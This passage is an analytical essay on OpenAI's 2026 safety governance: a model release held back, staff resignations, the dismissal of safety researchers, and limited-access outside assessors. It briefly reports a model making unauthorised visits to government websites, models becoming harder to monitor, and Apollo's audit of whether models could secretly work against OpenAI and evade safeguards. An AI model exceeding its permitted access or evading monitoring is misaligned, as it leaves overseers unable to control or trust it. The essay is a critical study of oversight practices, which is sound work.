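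GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence for staff judgement, since the Associated Press attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and Jain described a specific fault. But the surrounding events complicate the case. OpenAI had paused training the week before, after disclosing the unauthorised visits to government websites, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by holding the model back, as GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two smaller GPT-6 models the previous week and promised more soon.

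OpenAI's motive is hard to infer from the date of the announcement, which came a day before its annual developer conference. The timing could reflect unusual candour or careful planning, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported the delay first, so OpenAI may have been responding to a leak about an earlier decision.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and in September 2026 it held back a model that worried its researchers. The rules it adopted in between may explain the change, but so may the several public accidents it had just had with a far more dangerous kind of model. Dated records would help distinguish these explanations. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended against GPT-6.1 Astra before the government websites came up, publicity would be a much weaker explanation.

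### What staff say about the pace

In April 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness, replied that automation had let the company strike "a good balance". He could be right, because computers can run a fixed set of tests much faster than people can. But the GPT-4o review went wrong in the work that people still have to do, which is reading the results and considering what the tests leave out.

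David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and criticised the company's pace in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, Robinson says that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. He blames culture more than missing rules, and thinks laws alone will not fix it. He wants AI laboratories to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems catch human errors before they cause disasters. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

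Robinson's three and a half years at the company included twelve launches, an average of one every three or four months, so he saw many more reviews than an outside critic could. His testimony fits what the queue model predicts for a team that is always busy. But people who resign in protest are likely to be less satisfied than those who stay, and his essay about culture does not identify a particular release that a longer review would have changed.

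Accounts from Meta are also divided. A former executive told Allyn and Bond that launching more products with less scrutiny creates higher risks. Another former employee called the faster reviews almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of each launch regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. Both spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, so readers cannot judge how much of the new system they had seen.

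OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, raised the question of retaliation more sharply. They had sent OpenAI's directors and safety committees a letter about their concerns and also published it. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying CNBC, reports that they asked the company to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor and oversee. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed with the letter's basic principle and was investing heavily in keeping its models monitorable.

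OpenAI's report on Astra shows why the principle is hard to apply. The company agrees that it should be able to monitor its models, yet it released one that it found harder to monitor than the last. A board could turn the principle into a rule, for example that no model may do worse than its predecessor on a fixed set of monitoring tests unless the committee approves the exception in writing. Without such a limit, each model can be slightly harder to monitor than the one before, much as the hospital team moved towards automatic cancellations in four small steps.

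Outsiders cannot determine why OpenAI dismissed the three employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, says the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. That could be true even if their views had made them unpopular. Whatever the reason, other employees may now hesitate to write to the committee or speak freely to outside researchers. One safeguard would be to have the committee examine the dismissal of anyone who has recently written to it, before the dismissal takes effect.

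### Outside assessors with limited access

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match a promise by its rival Anthropic to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Mowshowitz describes the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
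| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details from the two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
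| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers object that these conditions make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

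OpenAI defends the conditions as a balance between deep access, security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence. It says the assessors receive some of the same material as its researchers, including source code, training data and unreleased models. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the narrow scope, still considers the projects a reasonable first step. There are sound reasons to restrict access to a model that can break into well-protected systems, but they apply much less to a conversation with an employee about how the company decided to release the model.

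Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for what employees say. Apollo cannot publish a finding from a conversation with them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo may report only that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding.

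None of these agreements, as described, lets an assessor delay a release. Assessors can give evidence to the people who decide, but those people may be the same executives who want to launch. Transluce's second project, planned for about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest to examining who decides. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions, which could show whether a bad result has ever stopped a release.
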